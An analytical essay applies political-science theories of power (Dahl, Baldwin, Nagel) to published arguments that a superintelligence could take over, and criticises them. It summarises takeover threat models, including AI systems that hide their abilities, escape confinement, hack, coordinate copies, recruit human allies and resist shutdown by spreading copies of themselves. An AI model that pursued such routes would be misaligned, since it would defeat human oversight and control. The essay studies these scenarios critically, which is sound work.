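# Power over whom, and to do what: scope and domain in claims that superintelligence would be powerful

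## What a complete statement about power contains

"A superintelligence would be able to take over" is a common claim about power in debates about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all fields. A takeover happens when AI systems seize enough power to disempower humanity. Even with both terms defined, the claim is missing a good deal. One speaker may picture a single program that escapes from a laboratory's computers and defeats alert governments within weeks. Another may picture millions of systems acting together after people have spent thirty years handing them factories, armies and ministries. Both speakers could make the same claim, but evidence for the second scenario might not support the first at all.

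Political scientists had the same problem with claims such as "the United States is the greatest power in the world". From 1950 onwards, several of them worked out what such a claim must contain before anyone can test it. The international relations scholar David Baldwin argued in *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979) that it must specify who is influencing whom, and with respect to what.

### From possession to relation

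An older school treated power as something a state owns. Baldwin, in *Power and International Relations*, his chapter for the *Handbook of International Relations*, traces the idea back to the eighteenth century, when writers thought they could measure a state's power by its population, territory, wealth, armies and navies. One adds up the items and ranks the states. Ray Cline, a former deputy director for intelligence at the CIA, took this about as far as it will go in his *World Power Assessment* (1975), with a formula:

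perceived power = (critical mass + economic capability + military capability) × (strategic purpose + will)

Cline scored the power of forty countries, partly on "critical mass", which is population plus territory. He gave the United States 35 units and the Soviet Union 67.5, but these scores don't show what either country could get anyone to do. Baldwin objected that Cline gave little or no indication that the resources that get one government to do one thing may be useless, or worse, for getting another government to do something else.

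Harold Lasswell and Abraham Kaplan developed the alternative in *Power and Society* (1950), which some scholars regard as the turning point between the two approaches. They held that power can rest on many different bases, each useful for different things, and that all cases of power have only one thing in common, which is that they affect what somebody does. One has to look at the actors in the particular situation to learn what is affected and on what basis.

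In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the Yale political scientist Robert Dahl defined power by saying that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. In Dahl's example, a man stands on a street corner and commands every driver to keep to the right. They all do, but most people would think him mad if he claimed power over them, since they would have kept to the right anyway. A policeman who orders traffic to turn at a junction where most of it usually goes straight on does have power over the drivers, because they turn when most would otherwise have gone straight.

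Power in this sense is a relation between two parties. Tanks, money or a reputation for keeping one's word count as power resources only because of how they affect a particular party in a specified situation, so whether they count depends on what that party wants and fears. Baldwin notes that threats work badly on masochists, and that oil and uranium were not power resources before the nineteenth century because no one had a use for them.

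Dahl attached two seemingly trivial conditions to the definition: A's act must come before B's response, and there must be some connection between A and B. He valued them because they let researchers rule out many supposed cases of power early on. For example, a company's president may seem to run it, but the head of sales may have proposed every new policy to him first. The second condition is more useful for claims about AI. However capable a system is, it has no power over people with whom it has no connection, either directly or through those who read its output.

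Dahl limited the power relation to human beings and human groups. The definition does not seem to need this restriction, since an AI system can act before a person responds and can change what that person does. It is less settled whether A must also want the result. Dahl's 1957 measure of power does not depend on A's intent. He later revised the definition so that A's preferences lead to the change in B's behaviour, partly to better cover cases where B complies before A asks. Baldwin, in *The Faces of Power Revisited*, argues that the word "get" in the original definition already implied purpose. The dispute matters little for claims about takeover, because "seize" already implies an aim, but it would matter for a claim that AI systems will disempower people by accident.

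### Scope, domain, weight, costs and means

If power is understood as a relation, it can be large on one dimension and small on another. The Handbook chapter has the clearest definitions of the most important dimensions.

*Scope* is the aspect of B's behaviour that A affects. Baldwin uses "behaviour" broadly to include beliefs, expectations and emotions. Japan, for example, may have more influence on economic issues than on military ones, and North Korea the reverse.

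*Domain* refers to the number or size of the actors subject to A's influence. Russia's domain today is smaller than the Soviet Union's was.

Writers on AI often use "domain" differently. When they call a system better than people "in every domain", they mean fields of activity such as chemistry, programming or persuasion, which is closer to Baldwin's scope. The difference matters because a system could lead in every field and still have an empty domain in Baldwin's sense, with nobody subject to its power. Dahl's 1957 article uses the word in yet another sense, referring to the "source, domain, or base" of a president's power. Here, "domain" always means the actors subject to the power, and "field" means an area of activity.

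*Weight* is the probability that the attempt succeeds. A country with a 30 per cent chance of achieving its aims in trade negotiations is less powerful, other things being equal, than one with a 90 per cent chance. Dahl's own measure, which he called the amount of power, has a subtraction in it:

M = P(B does x, if A acts) − P(B does x, if A does not act)

In his example, a student named Jones has a one in a hundred chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If a polite request from his professor doesn't change that chance, M is zero and the professor has no power over Jones's holiday reading by that means. If a threat to fail him raises the chance to 99 in a hundred, M is 0.98. M can also be negative, as with a boy who would have stayed at home but goes swimming whenever his father asks him to mow the lawn.

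Subtracting the baseline probability prevents the mistake of judging power by outcomes alone. In *Inter-nation influence revisited* (1971), Baldwin compares a nation that raises the chance of the outcome it wants from 0.1 to 0.9 but doesn't get it with a nation that raises the chance from 0.8 to 0.9 and does. The first looks weak, but it changed the probability far more. He suspected that nuclear deterrence owed some of its good reputation to this effect, since a state that deters an attack is usually preventing something unlikely, whereas economic sanctions usually aim to bring about something unlikely. The same applies to forecasts of takeover. If people would have handed control to machines anyway, we can infer little from the machines' being in control about what they could have forced on anyone.

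A complete statement about power includes the *costs* to both the actor and the target. Baldwin wrote in 1971 that few Americans would have thought their country's effort in Vietnam appropriate if success had required accepting anarchy at home. The economic sanctions then in force against Rhodesia might not change its government's behaviour, but they made its policies more expensive. Some theorists count the ability to impose such costs as a kind of power even when the target never gives in. An AI system able to wreck a country's electricity grid would have this kind of power over the country but might still be unable to govern it.

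*Means* are the ways of exercising influence. Baldwin sorts the means states use into symbolic, economic, military and diplomatic. Symbolic means include simply giving information. For example, one country may influence another by informing it that HIV causes AIDS.

No one has found a way to combine these dimensions into a single measure of power. Dahl could get ten students to attend a Friday afternoon examination with near certainty, while the New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the limit. Dahl thought that any judgment about which of them had more power would be arbitrary unless one was ready to treat the two relationships as comparable. Similarly, there is no agreed scale for judging whether an AI system would be "more powerful than humanity" until someone specifies at what tasks.

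### Why "X has power" is incomplete

Dahl asked for such details on practical grounds. He wrote that saying the President has some power over Congress is not empty, but not very useful either. His student Jack Nagel went further in *The Descriptive Analysis of Power* (1975), in a passage that Baldwin quotes with approval.

1. Power is a kind of causation. When A has power over B, something about A brings about, at least in part, a change in B.
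2. A causal statement needs a cause and an effect. "X causes" and "X can cause" are nonsense as they stand.
3. "X has power" names a cause and no effect. It may sound sensible, but it has the same gap.
4. To fill the gap one must state the outcome, which means saying whose behaviour changes (the domain) and in what respect (the scope).

The argument depends mostly on its first step. Dahl declined in 1957 to identify power with cause, because he wanted to avoid the philosophical problems about causation that go back to Hume. This helps a critic less than it may appear to, since Dahl's definition also compares what B does with what B would otherwise have done, which is much the same as testing for a cause. However, the argument shows only that a claim about power that omits scope and domain is incomplete, not that it is false, and listeners often fill in the missing parts correctly from context.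 Baldwin therefore asks only that scope and domain be "specified or implied".

Baldwin also allows scope and domain to be broad. As Nagel put it, the class of outcomes "may contain a few similar members or many diverse elements". By this standard, "power over every human being in every respect" is a complete and meaningful statement, but it is a very strong one that needs much more evidence than "power to get the staff of one bank to reveal their passwords". Some scholars object that having to specify scope and domain makes prediction or generalisation nearly impossible. Baldwin replies that it is easier to judge whether an architect has enough materials after asking whether the plan is for a birdhouse or a cathedral.

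Scope and domain are his minimum. Harold and Margaret Sprout, who brought the relational idea into the study of international politics, argued that one can assess a state's capabilities only within a "policy-contingency framework", a set of assumptions about who is trying to get whom to do what, when, where and by what means. In Baldwin's example, one can't estimate Guatemala's potential power without knowing whether the issue is a border dispute with El Salvador or a trade agreement with the United States. The Sprouts conceded that covering every country in every contingency would take millions of frameworks. They proposed dropping remote contingencies, such as a military confrontation between Canada and the United States, and working on those likely to shape events.

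Baldwin treated the Sprouts' longer list as roughly equivalent to scope and domain for the purposes of his 1979 article. The extra items are harder to leave implied with AI. Readers of a book on the Cold War know roughly which decade and which armies the author means, but two people discussing superintelligence may be imagining quite different machines, decades apart.

### A bridge hand in a poker game

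Baldwin used these distinctions mainly to explain what he called the paradox of unrealized power, in which a country that analysts rate as strong fails against one they rate as weak, as the United States did in Vietnam. One common explanation is that the strong country had the cards but lacked the skill or will to play them well. Baldwin preferred the explanation that it had a great bridge hand but happened to be playing poker. Bridge players value high cards and long suits in a hand of thirteen, while poker players look for pairs, runs and flushes among five cards, so a strong holding in one game may be worth little in the other.

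In his examples, planes loaded with nuclear weapons may help to deter a nuclear attack, but they may have been irrelevant to a short-notice rescue of the *Pueblo*, an American naval vessel that North Korea captured in 1968. A resource can even become a handicap, as nuclear weapons would in a New Haven mayoral election, where threatening the voters with nuclear attack is a guaranteed way to lose.

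Baldwin held his preference because an analyst who can blame any failure on clumsy execution never has to admit a mistake. He imagines an analyst who cannot understand how a country with so many two-headed goats and asses' jawbones lost the Third World War, and who concludes that its leaders must have lacked commitment. Baldwin considers skill one more resource, which the analyst should count before the event.

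In the card-game comparison, a superintelligence would by definition play its cards far better than people do, so poor play is largely ruled out as a reason it might fail. It could still fail if it lacked cards that count in the game in question. The comparison is useful only where resources are low in fungibility, meaning that a resource useful on one issue is hard to use on another. Baldwin thought political resources as a group were low in fungibility, but he ranked money, time and information among the more fungible, and intelligence may well belong with them.

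### The questions to ask

Baldwin's minimum does not list opposition separately, though opposition recurs in the older literature. Max Weber defined power as the probability that an actor can carry out his will "despite resistance". According to *Power and Luck* (2012), the political theorist Brian Barry distinguished luck, the probability of getting what one wants without trying, from decisiveness, the increase in that probability if one tries. In Barry's view, an actor has more power the more opposition he can overcome. An AI system that gets its way while nobody is watching has therefore demonstrated less power than one that gets its way against people trying to stop it.

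With opposition added, and with the starting position that Dahl's talk of bases and connections already implies, anyone who says that a superintelligence would be powerful has eight questions to answer:

- Who has the power? It could be one system, many copies of it, or systems from rival developers that would first have to cooperate.
- Over whom? This is the domain, anything from a company's staff to everyone alive.
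- To do what? This is the scope. Making people obey, shutting them out of decisions and killing them are different achievements.
- By what means, for example persuasion, payment, hacking or weapons?
- From what starting position, in access, money and machines?
- Against what opposition? The targets may suspect nothing, or they may be forewarned and have capable AI systems of their own.
- By when?
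- With what probability, and how likely was the same outcome without the attempt?

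## What arguments about AI takeover state and what they leave open

The best-known arguments about AI takeover answer some of these eight questions carefully and barely address others. In *Superintelligence* (2014), which gave later writers much of their vocabulary, Bostrom defines a *decisive strategic advantage* as technological and other advantages large enough for a project to achieve complete world domination. He thinks a project that controlled the world's first superintelligence would probably have one. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), on his blog Cold Takes, that AI systems no more capable than people could overpower humanity through their numbers. His colleague Joseph Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), split the argument for such a risk into six premises and estimated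 the probability that all of them are true.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares claim that if anyone builds an artificial superintelligence (ASI) with anything like present methods, everyone on Earth will die. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warned of extinction years before any of the current AI companies existed. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), written for scholars of international relations, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung warn that a race between the United States and China could end with humanity losing control to the machines.

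| | Bostrom | Karnofsky | Carlsmith | Yudkowsky and Soares | Rendall and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who? | A project, or the system itself | Hundreds of millions of copies acting together | One system or many, in aggregate | Any ASI, whoever builds it | A state with ASI, or the ASI itself |
| Over whom? | The whole world | All of humanity combined | Nearly all humans | Everyone on Earth | Other states, or all humans |
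| To do what? | Dominate completely, perhaps exterminate | Kill, enslave or forcibly contain | Disempower permanently | Kill | Dominate, or take control of the human future |
| By what means? | Six "superpowers", many possible routes | Recruits, money, hacking, weapons | Eleven factors, none of them essential | Open, apart from one illustrative story | Copying itself, persuasion, hacking, bargaining |
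| From what start? | Software, perhaps on an isolated computer | The developer's own computers | Systems already in use | A system built with roughly current methods | A race between two nuclear powers |
| Against what opposition? | No rival superintelligence | Humans who can't rely on their own AI systems | Humans with AI defences, and rival AI systems | Humanity, which loses | Rival states, or humans compared to small children |
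| By when? | No date | AI arrives around 2036; no date for defeat | 2070 | No date | No date |
| How likely? | "Probably", for the first project | "Could" | About 5%, later over 10% | Near certain once someone builds it | Not a foregone conclusion |

The word "takeover" specifies the target and, roughly, the outcome. The longer texts also cover the means, the starting position and the opposition. They list possible means, and what they say about the opposition is often an assumption.

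### Target and outcome

The host of the podcast Clearer Thinking began an interview with Soares by asking whether superhuman AI is going to kill us all if we build it. The question specifies both a target (all of us) and an outcome (death). Carlsmith qualifies "all of humanity" with a sign for "approximately", and some of the other texts should be read with the same qualification. For example, Karnofsky imagines AI systems recruiting human allies, some of them with genuine promises of better treatment once the machines are in charge.

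The arguments differ more in the outcomes they describe. Karnofsky means a literal defeat, in which AI systems could kill, enslave or forcibly contain all of us, and he explicitly excludes subtle manipulation and a less informed public. Bostrom's routes to power include hijacking political processes and biasing the flow of information. Carlsmith allows that a system might gain power mainly by peaceful means, such as selling people valuable goods and services. Suppose machines came to make every important decision without any violence. Carlsmith would count this as disempowerment if people had permanently lost control of the machines. Karnofsky's definition would cover it only if the machines could also kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone.

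Yudkowsky and Soares claim that everyone dies, which is different from claiming that an AI would rule people. A system that releases a lethal pathogen doesn't need anyone to obey it, so evidence that AI can help design pathogens supports a claim about killing much more than one about governing. The system also doesn't have to intend to kill anyone. Bostrom imagines machines that destroy the human habitat by covering the Earth with solar panels and nuclear reactors. Rendall and colleagues think the greatest concern is an ASI that harms people as a by-product, for instance by consuming resources people need.

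Carlsmith also requires the loss to be permanent. Extinction is permanent, but in any milder outcome the systems must keep their power against everyone who later tries to take it back. He calls the step from seeking power to getting and keeping it "non-trivial", especially on large scales.

### Who holds the power

In Bostrom's book, the holder of the power changes from one chapter to the next. His chapter on decisive strategic advantage is about projects and the people behind them, and it traces control of the atomic bomb from its scientists through the US military and government to the American electorate. In the following chapter, he writes that the "more immediate locus of the power" is the system itself, which might assert itself against the project that built it as well as against the rest of the world. He points out the change and calls it paramount in importance, but he uses "decisive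 strategic advantage" for both cases.

Rendall and colleagues consider the same two possible holders of power. A state that gained a decisive advantage through ASI could turn the anarchy of international relations into a hierarchy with itself at the top, but an ASI that escaped control might take that place instead. Yudkowsky and Soares accuse some founders of AI companies of overlooking the second possibility. They write that these founders spoke of superintelligence as a source of vast powers that the founders assumed they would control, and that many of them thought the main danger was that the wrong people might "have" it.

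A state can rule the world through an ASI only if the ASI does what the state wants, whereas in a machine takeover it doesn't. A finding that AI systems reliably follow instructions would therefore make rule by a state more likely and a machine takeover less likely. The state also starts with an army, a treasury and guarded data centres, while a rogue system may have to hide from the owner of the computers it runs on. The state's rulers are inside the domain only in a machine takeover.

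Karnofsky gives the most exact answer to "who" because he calculates a number. He adapts his figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which measures computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps.

1. Suppose that the first AI system able to do anything a person can do working remotely from a computer takes 10^30 FLOP to train.
2. Suppose that running one copy of it takes 10^14 FLOP per second.
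3. The computing power that trained the system could then run copies for 10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds in total, which is about 300 million years.
4. That is enough to run several hundred million copies for about a year each.

There would be over a thousand times as many AI copies as Intel or Google has staff, equal to 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to run more copies on the hardware they had, until there were billions. The argument doesn't depend on the copies having superhuman intelligence. Karnofsky compares them to a huge and fast-growing population of skilled humans on another planet who try to bring down civilisation using only the Internet.

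The argument requires the copies to act together, and Karnofsky assumes that they will. He asks readers to imagine that people, for some weird reason, consistently build AI systems that coordinate to overthrow humanity. In a footnote, he suggests that the systems could coordinate by emailing each other. His answer to whether a balance of power would protect us if many companies and governments had AI also depends on this assumption. He replies that what matters is the total number and resources of AIs compared with humans, which is a good reply if all the AIs are on one side. If half of them stayed loyal to their owners, his count of several hundred million copies would include AIs fighting on both sides.

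Bostrom mostly pictures a single agent, which could stay united more easily than a group of people. Human conspirators have to worry about betrayal. If sixty people out of a hundred can seize power, thirty-five of them may then push out the other twenty-five. A single unified AI would not have this problem, nor would it have disgruntled employees for competitors to poach. Carlsmith's argument doesn't require unity. He points out that no single human or institution rules the world, yet chimpanzees have very little power compared with humans. Many AI systems could likewise compete and bargain among themselves while people had no say. His claim is mainly about who loses power, and it could be true even if no AI system had much power over the others.

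Human allies complicate the question further. In the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, one reader cited the Spanish conquests in the Americas as an example of decisive strategic advantage, since a few hundred men twice conquered an empire. Others objected that the Spanish had also relied on disease, hostages and large numbers of local rebels. Daniel Kokotajlo answered that an AI would have such help too, and that a takeover might look like a world war between human factions with the AI as strategic adviser to one of them. This is a fair answer, but it changes the claim from an AI overpowering humanity with its own resources to an AI getting particular groups of people to fight on its side. That leaves open which groups would do so and what the AI could offer them.

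### Skills in place of means

Bostrom saw that a score for intelligence would not show what a system could achieve. If we somehow learned that a future AI would have an IQ of 6,455, he writes, we would have no idea what it could actually do. He therefore lists six strategically important tasks, and says that a system that sufficiently excels at one of them has the corresponding "cognitive superpower":

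- *Intelligence amplification*: the system makes itself more intelligent.
- *Strategizing*: it achieves distant goals and overcomes intelligent opposition.
- *Social manipulation*: it recruits human support, persuades its gatekeepers to let it out of confinement, and persuades states and organisations to adopt some course of action.
- *Hacking*: it takes over computers, steals money, escapes confinement, or hijacks infrastructure and military robots.
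- *Technology research*: it creates a military force or a surveillance system, or colonises space.
- *Economic productivity*: it earns wealth with which to buy influence, services and hardware.

Parts of this list come close to what Baldwin asked for. "Persuade the gatekeepers to let the system out" specifies a domain, the gatekeepers, and a scope, letting the system out, so it could be tested. "Persuade states to adopt some course of action" is much vaguer, since it covers both persuading a state to buy software and persuading it to disarm.

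The argument depends a good deal on what it takes to excel "sufficiently". On Grace's reading in *Superintelligence 8* (2014), a power counts as super only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation. The definition therefore already accounts for opposition, since a system with the hacking superpower must be better at hacking than everyone else put together. This reading makes it much easier to argue that a system with all six superpowers could take over, but harder to show that a superintelligence would have them.

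Bostrom thinks that a full-blown superintelligence would have all six. But he defines superintelligence by comparison with human cognitive performance, and a mind could greatly outperform any individual person without outperforming eight billion people with their institutions and machines. Carlsmith points out that outperforming the best individual workers, even by a wide margin, does not imply outperforming the best human groups equipped with the best technology, including AI systems that work for them.

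Carlsmith's argument requires less than superintelligence. It concerns AI systems that make plans, understand how gaining power would help them, and have *advanced capability*. A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans on some set of tasks which, when performed at an advanced level, "grant significant power in today's world". His examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military and political strategy.

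The definition's phrase about granting power assumes that doing these tasks very well gives a system power, but doesn't specify over whom. Carlsmith admits that the standard is imprecise, and that the tasks that give power can change dramatically as society and technology change. The second admission is more serious, because "today's world" is the world of 2021. A brilliant military strategist, for example, is less of an asset to a country when its rivals have strategists just as good. Carlsmith also says that he prefers to include systems that might turn out not to be very threatening. He has not heard of a capability threshold that is both necessary and sufficient for danger, and he doubts that one exists.

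Carlsmith then names eleven factors that could matter in a competition for power between AI systems and people: capability enhancement, secrecy, hacking, compute, financial resources, automated infrastructure, human labour, social influence, technology development, coordination, and destructive capacity. Several overlap with Bostrom's superpowers, which are all skills, but Carlsmith also includes things a system would have to acquire, such as money and factories. He offers the list partly to show that even very capable systems may face important constraints.

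Bostrom, Karnofsky, and Yudkowsky and Soares do not commit to a single route to takeover. Bostrom warns against fixating on the details of his scenario, and Karnofsky calls his own appendix on methods "necessarily speculative". Yudkowsky and Soares tell one takeover story at length, but rest their case on the idea that one can foresee a defeat without foreseeing the moves, as when playing a chess engine. Their position is hard to refute piecemeal because blocking one route leaves the others open. But the number of routes is weak evidence, since ten routes that all depend on the same stolen computers would all fail if the theft failed.

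### Starting position and opposition

Bostrom argues that the strength of the opposition depends largely on the speed of the *takeoff*, the transition from human-level AI to strong superintelligence. If the takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, he thinks the first project will almost certainly finish before a second begins, whereas over years or decades several projects will probably go through it at the same time. For comparison, he roughly estimates how long the second country took to catch up with the first in six strategic technologies of the twentieth century. The estimates range from one month for human spaceflight to sixty months for missiles with several independently targeted warheads.

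Bostrom imagines a takeoff of medium length, lasting a year. A system takes nine months to reach the "crossover", when it contributes most of the effort to improve itself, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. A project with a six-month head start therefore finishes three months before its rival reaches the crossover. Bostrom concludes that the leader would have a decisive strategic advantage and could disable the other project. His calculation shows how a lead in intelligence could grow, but leaves open how the leader would disable a project in another country, which might have nuclear weapons.

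Bostrom's takeover scenario begins after this contest is over, when the superintelligence "has as yet no peers". The system starts as mere software, perhaps on an isolated computer, and conceals its abilities while it prepares. Bostrom also stipulates that it will not adopt a plan so stupid that even present-day humans can foresee how it would fail. That is reasonable for a mind far cleverer than ours, but it doesn't establish what the system has to work with, just as skill in Baldwin's card game doesn't determine which cards a player holds.

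In the discussion of Bostrom's chapter on decisive strategic advantage, the AI researcher Paul Christiano considered what a small group would need to gain such an advantage. A team with a billion-dollar budget would still be smaller than the world's militaries if its productivity rose a thousandfold, and would account for only a modest fraction of world output if it rose ten-thousandfold. Theft would help only if the team was better at it than the rest of the world. Christiano thought it more likely that others would confiscate a dominant firm's assets by force. He granted that a sophisticated AI might do reasonably well in an all-out conflict with the unprepared world of 2014, but he would have been surprised if the world was still so unprepared once human-level AI looked plausible. He agreed with Bostrom that a very fast and surprising jump in capability would change the picture.

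Bostrom suggests that the United States may have had, or been able to achieve, a decisive military advantage from 1945 to 1949, when it was the only nuclear power. One of Grace's readers doubted this, because the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its army, most of its manufacturing capacity and a large part of its territory to the Germans. If he is right, the United States could have destroyed several Soviet cities and still not had power over the Soviet government. Grace added that the United States was a large fraction of the world, and that a small group would have found it much harder to dominate the world this way.

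Karnofsky describes two starting positions. In the first, people have already built huge numbers of AI systems and put them to work throughout the economy, perhaps also in drones and other weapons. The systems mostly behave well until they see a real chance of winning. Because most servers are in a few places that people could attack or shut down, the systems first need at least one "headquarters" safe from shutdown, which human allies might rent for them. In the second, people build very few such systems, and a single one hacks into enough servers to run some copies of itself, recruits a few helpers and starts to make money. The second is much harder at first, because the system begins alone and must gain everything it needs unnoticed.

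Of the five texts, Carlsmith's gives the fullest account of the opposition an AI system would face if it tried to seize power. He writes that whether an attempt succeeds depends on both the system's absolute capability and the strength of the constraints and opposition it faces. Skill at hacking, for instance, matters only relative to the computer defences of the time. He expects people to have much better means of detecting and stopping bad behaviour by AI than they had in 2021, some of them provided by other AI systems. A system that tries to seize power might also have to compete or cooperate with other systems with different aims. He warns against ruling out strategies that people can't predict, but also against assuming that a system better than humans can do anything physically possible.

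Rendall and colleagues say an ASI could resist shutdown by spreading copies of itself through the Internet, persuading people to leave it running, or hacking into critical systems to gain bargaining power. But they rely on analogies to argue that it would win the overall contest. They say people have no more hope of controlling an ASI that resists them than small children have of controlling an adult or gorillas have of controlling us. In their view, the only chance to stop such a system would come before it reached superintelligence.

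These analogies assume that the stronger party starts with advantages besides intelligence. The adult has money, keys and the support of other adults, and humans facing gorillas have rifles and a civilisation behind them. Carlsmith notes that in many environments a person with no education and no help from others would probably do worse than a chimpanzee. An ASI that controls factories may resemble the adult among children, but one that has just been created on someone else's computers may not.

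Some analysts fear that AI could find and destroy a country's missile submarines and mobile launchers, or build a leak-proof missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could thwart such attempts and that even an ASI would struggle to overcome them. He also asks how anyone can usefully define something that, by hypothesis, we cannot conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that people speculating about whether an ASI could disarm a nuclear deterrent might be like gorillas pondering how humans could defeat them. They add that a threat may be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. Their reply is a good reason not to dismiss ASI as science fiction, but it is not evidence that anyone could find the submarines.

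### Dates and probabilities

Only Carlsmith gives both a deadline and a probability. In 2021 he put the probability of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5 per cent, and in May 2022 he raised it to over 10 per cent. These figures combine all six premises, so they also reflect his doubts about whether people will build such systems and whether the systems will seek power. They are lower than his probability that a system that tried to gain power would succeed, which is the figure that corresponds to weight. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043, which is at most a forecast that AI will try to gain power.

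None of the authors estimates how likely the same outcome would be without an attempt to bring it about, which Dahl's measure requires. Carlsmith partly addresses this by counting only disempowerment that AI systems impose on people who have lost control of them. This excludes a society that deliberately hands over its decisions. The distinction may be hard to apply in practice, since he also considers cases in which people could correct a system's behaviour but are unwilling to make the sacrifices this would require.

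### The complaints of Chapman and Benthall

The writer and former AI researcher David Chapman objected in *Better without AI* (2023) that writers on AI risk generally assume superintelligence will produce superpowers. He says they "rarely" examine which powers it would produce or how, and "never in detail". He thinks superintelligence should scare us only insofar as it grants such powers, and he suggests protecting against specific harms from specific, plausible powers.

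Bostrom lists six powers and their uses, and Karnofsky's appendix covers recruitment, money, servers and weapons, so Chapman's complaint is unfair to them if it means that they don't say which powers a superintelligence would have. It is fairer as a complaint that the arguments don't explain how greater intelligence would produce those powers. Bostrom explains what a system could do with a superpower for social manipulation, but says little about how greater intelligence would make it persuasive enough to sway a government. Carlsmith assumes that some tasks grant power, and Rendall and colleagues rely on comparisons with children and gorillas where Chapman would want an explanation.

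Chapman is especially suspicious of the argument that humans dominate chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent. For hundreds of thousands of years, he writes, humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees, and the technologies that changed this apparently came from cultural evolution rather than from any increase in innate intelligence. The computer scientist Ernest Davis made a related point in a review that Grace quotes in *Superintelligence 8*. Bostrom had suggested that a superintelligence might be to a human what a human is to a much simpler animal. Davis asked whether the relation might be more like that of an elephant to a mouse, where the elephant has a much larger brain but does not control what mice do.

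Sebastian Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, called Bostrom's definition of superintelligence "provocative but fuzzy" because it refers to virtually all "domains of interest" without specifying them. He argued that the only fields that matter for an *intelligence explosion*, a runaway process of self-improvement, are those that help a system become more intelligent. His complaint about unspecified domains also applies to Rendall and colleagues, who define human-level AI by performance on "most cognitive tasks". It applies less to Carlsmith, who gives examples of the tasks he means, and hardly at all to Karnofsky, whose systems can do whatever a remote worker can.

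Specifying fields more precisely would still leave the domain, in Baldwin's sense, open. Benthall provisionally accepts that a sufficiently intelligent system would gain a decisive strategic advantage, but he disputes how quickly a system could become that intelligent. He takes prediction as his test case and divides it into four factors: accurate computation, speed, prior assumptions and data. Accuracy has a maximum, hardware limits speed, and in his model a system has no intelligent way to improve its prior assumptions without new data. Further progress depends on hardware and data, which the system has to obtain from its surroundings. If he is right, a system confined to one data centre would improve more slowly than one with access to laboratories and markets, so its starting position would affect both how intelligent it became and what it could do with that intelligence.

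## Intelligence as success, as skill and as a resource

Chapman wanted writers on AI to explain how greater intelligence would produce power. Whether they need to depends on what they mean by intelligence. Some use the word for success in reaching goals, which makes a superintelligence powerful by definition. Others mean skill in using whatever one has, in which case the system's power depends heavily on what it has. One can also treat intelligence as a power resource, like money, troops or allies, but then one has to ask whom it gives power over, and to do what.

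### True by definition

The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter surveyed some seventy definitions of intelligence. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they reduced them to one: intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They had used the same sentence in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, partly because one can turn it into mathematics. An environment is whatever the agent acts on and gets rewards from, such as a maze, a board game or a stock market. The universal intelligence of an agent π is

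Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

with one term in the sum for every environment μ that a computer could simulate. To find a term:

1. Put the agent into the environment and work out V, the total reward it can expect there.
2. Find K, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. A simple maze has a short program, and world politics a very long one.
3. Multiply V by 2^(−K). A ten-bit environment gets a weight of 1/1,024, and a twenty-bit environment a weight of about a millionth.

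Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence gives more weight to simpler environments, as *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) explains. According to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), the measure is only a theoretical definition that nobody can use directly to evaluate a real system. How an agent earns its rewards makes no difference to its score. Legg and Hutter write that performing well in a wide range of environments "is all that matters", and they consider it superfluous or wrong to add limits on time or other resources to the definition.

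*AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent*, a forum post from 2026, goes further. Its author traces "intelligence" to Latin words meaning "choose between" and takes it to be whatever allows someone to choose what happens, even against active opposition. By this definition, an AI more intelligent than all humans can decide what happens whatever humans do. The author says that this is what the concept means and that no further steps of argument are needed.

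Given the definition, that is correct, but the missing steps are then needed to show that a system is superintelligent. Suppose a company builds a system that outperforms every human at mathematics, programming, planning and conversation. By the post's definition, nobody yet knows whether the system is more intelligent than humanity, because nobody knows whether it would get its way if people resisted. Calling it superintelligent requires showing that its abilities would overcome the resistance, which is what the argument was supposed to establish. The open question becomes whether a superintelligence will ever exist, rather than what one could do. The danger is that a writer changes the meaning of "superintelligence" partway through the argument, using test scores to argue that it is near and the definition to argue that nobody could stop it.

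Legg and Hutter's formula supports a weaker conclusion than the post's. The score is a weighted sum over all environments. The actual world, at the moment someone switches the system on, is only one of them, and it gets a minute weight because its program is very long. An agent could therefore score very high and still fail in the actual world. Even AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent with the highest possible score, only comes to perform as well in each environment as a general agent can. If no agent could take over the world from a particular isolated computer, AIXI couldn't either.

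Defining intelligence as success also makes it hard to use intelligence to explain success. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) makes this objection to the related idea that intelligence is adaptation to an environment. Migrating birds are well adapted, though partly by instinct, and calling them adapted doesn't explain why the ability to reason abstractly should count as intelligence. Similarly, if intelligence is getting one's way, then "it got its way because it was intelligent" explains nothing. Baldwin reports that Nagel treated power as a kind of causation partly to avoid such tautologies. Anyone who claims that intelligence causes power needs a way to assess a system's intelligence before knowing whether it wins.

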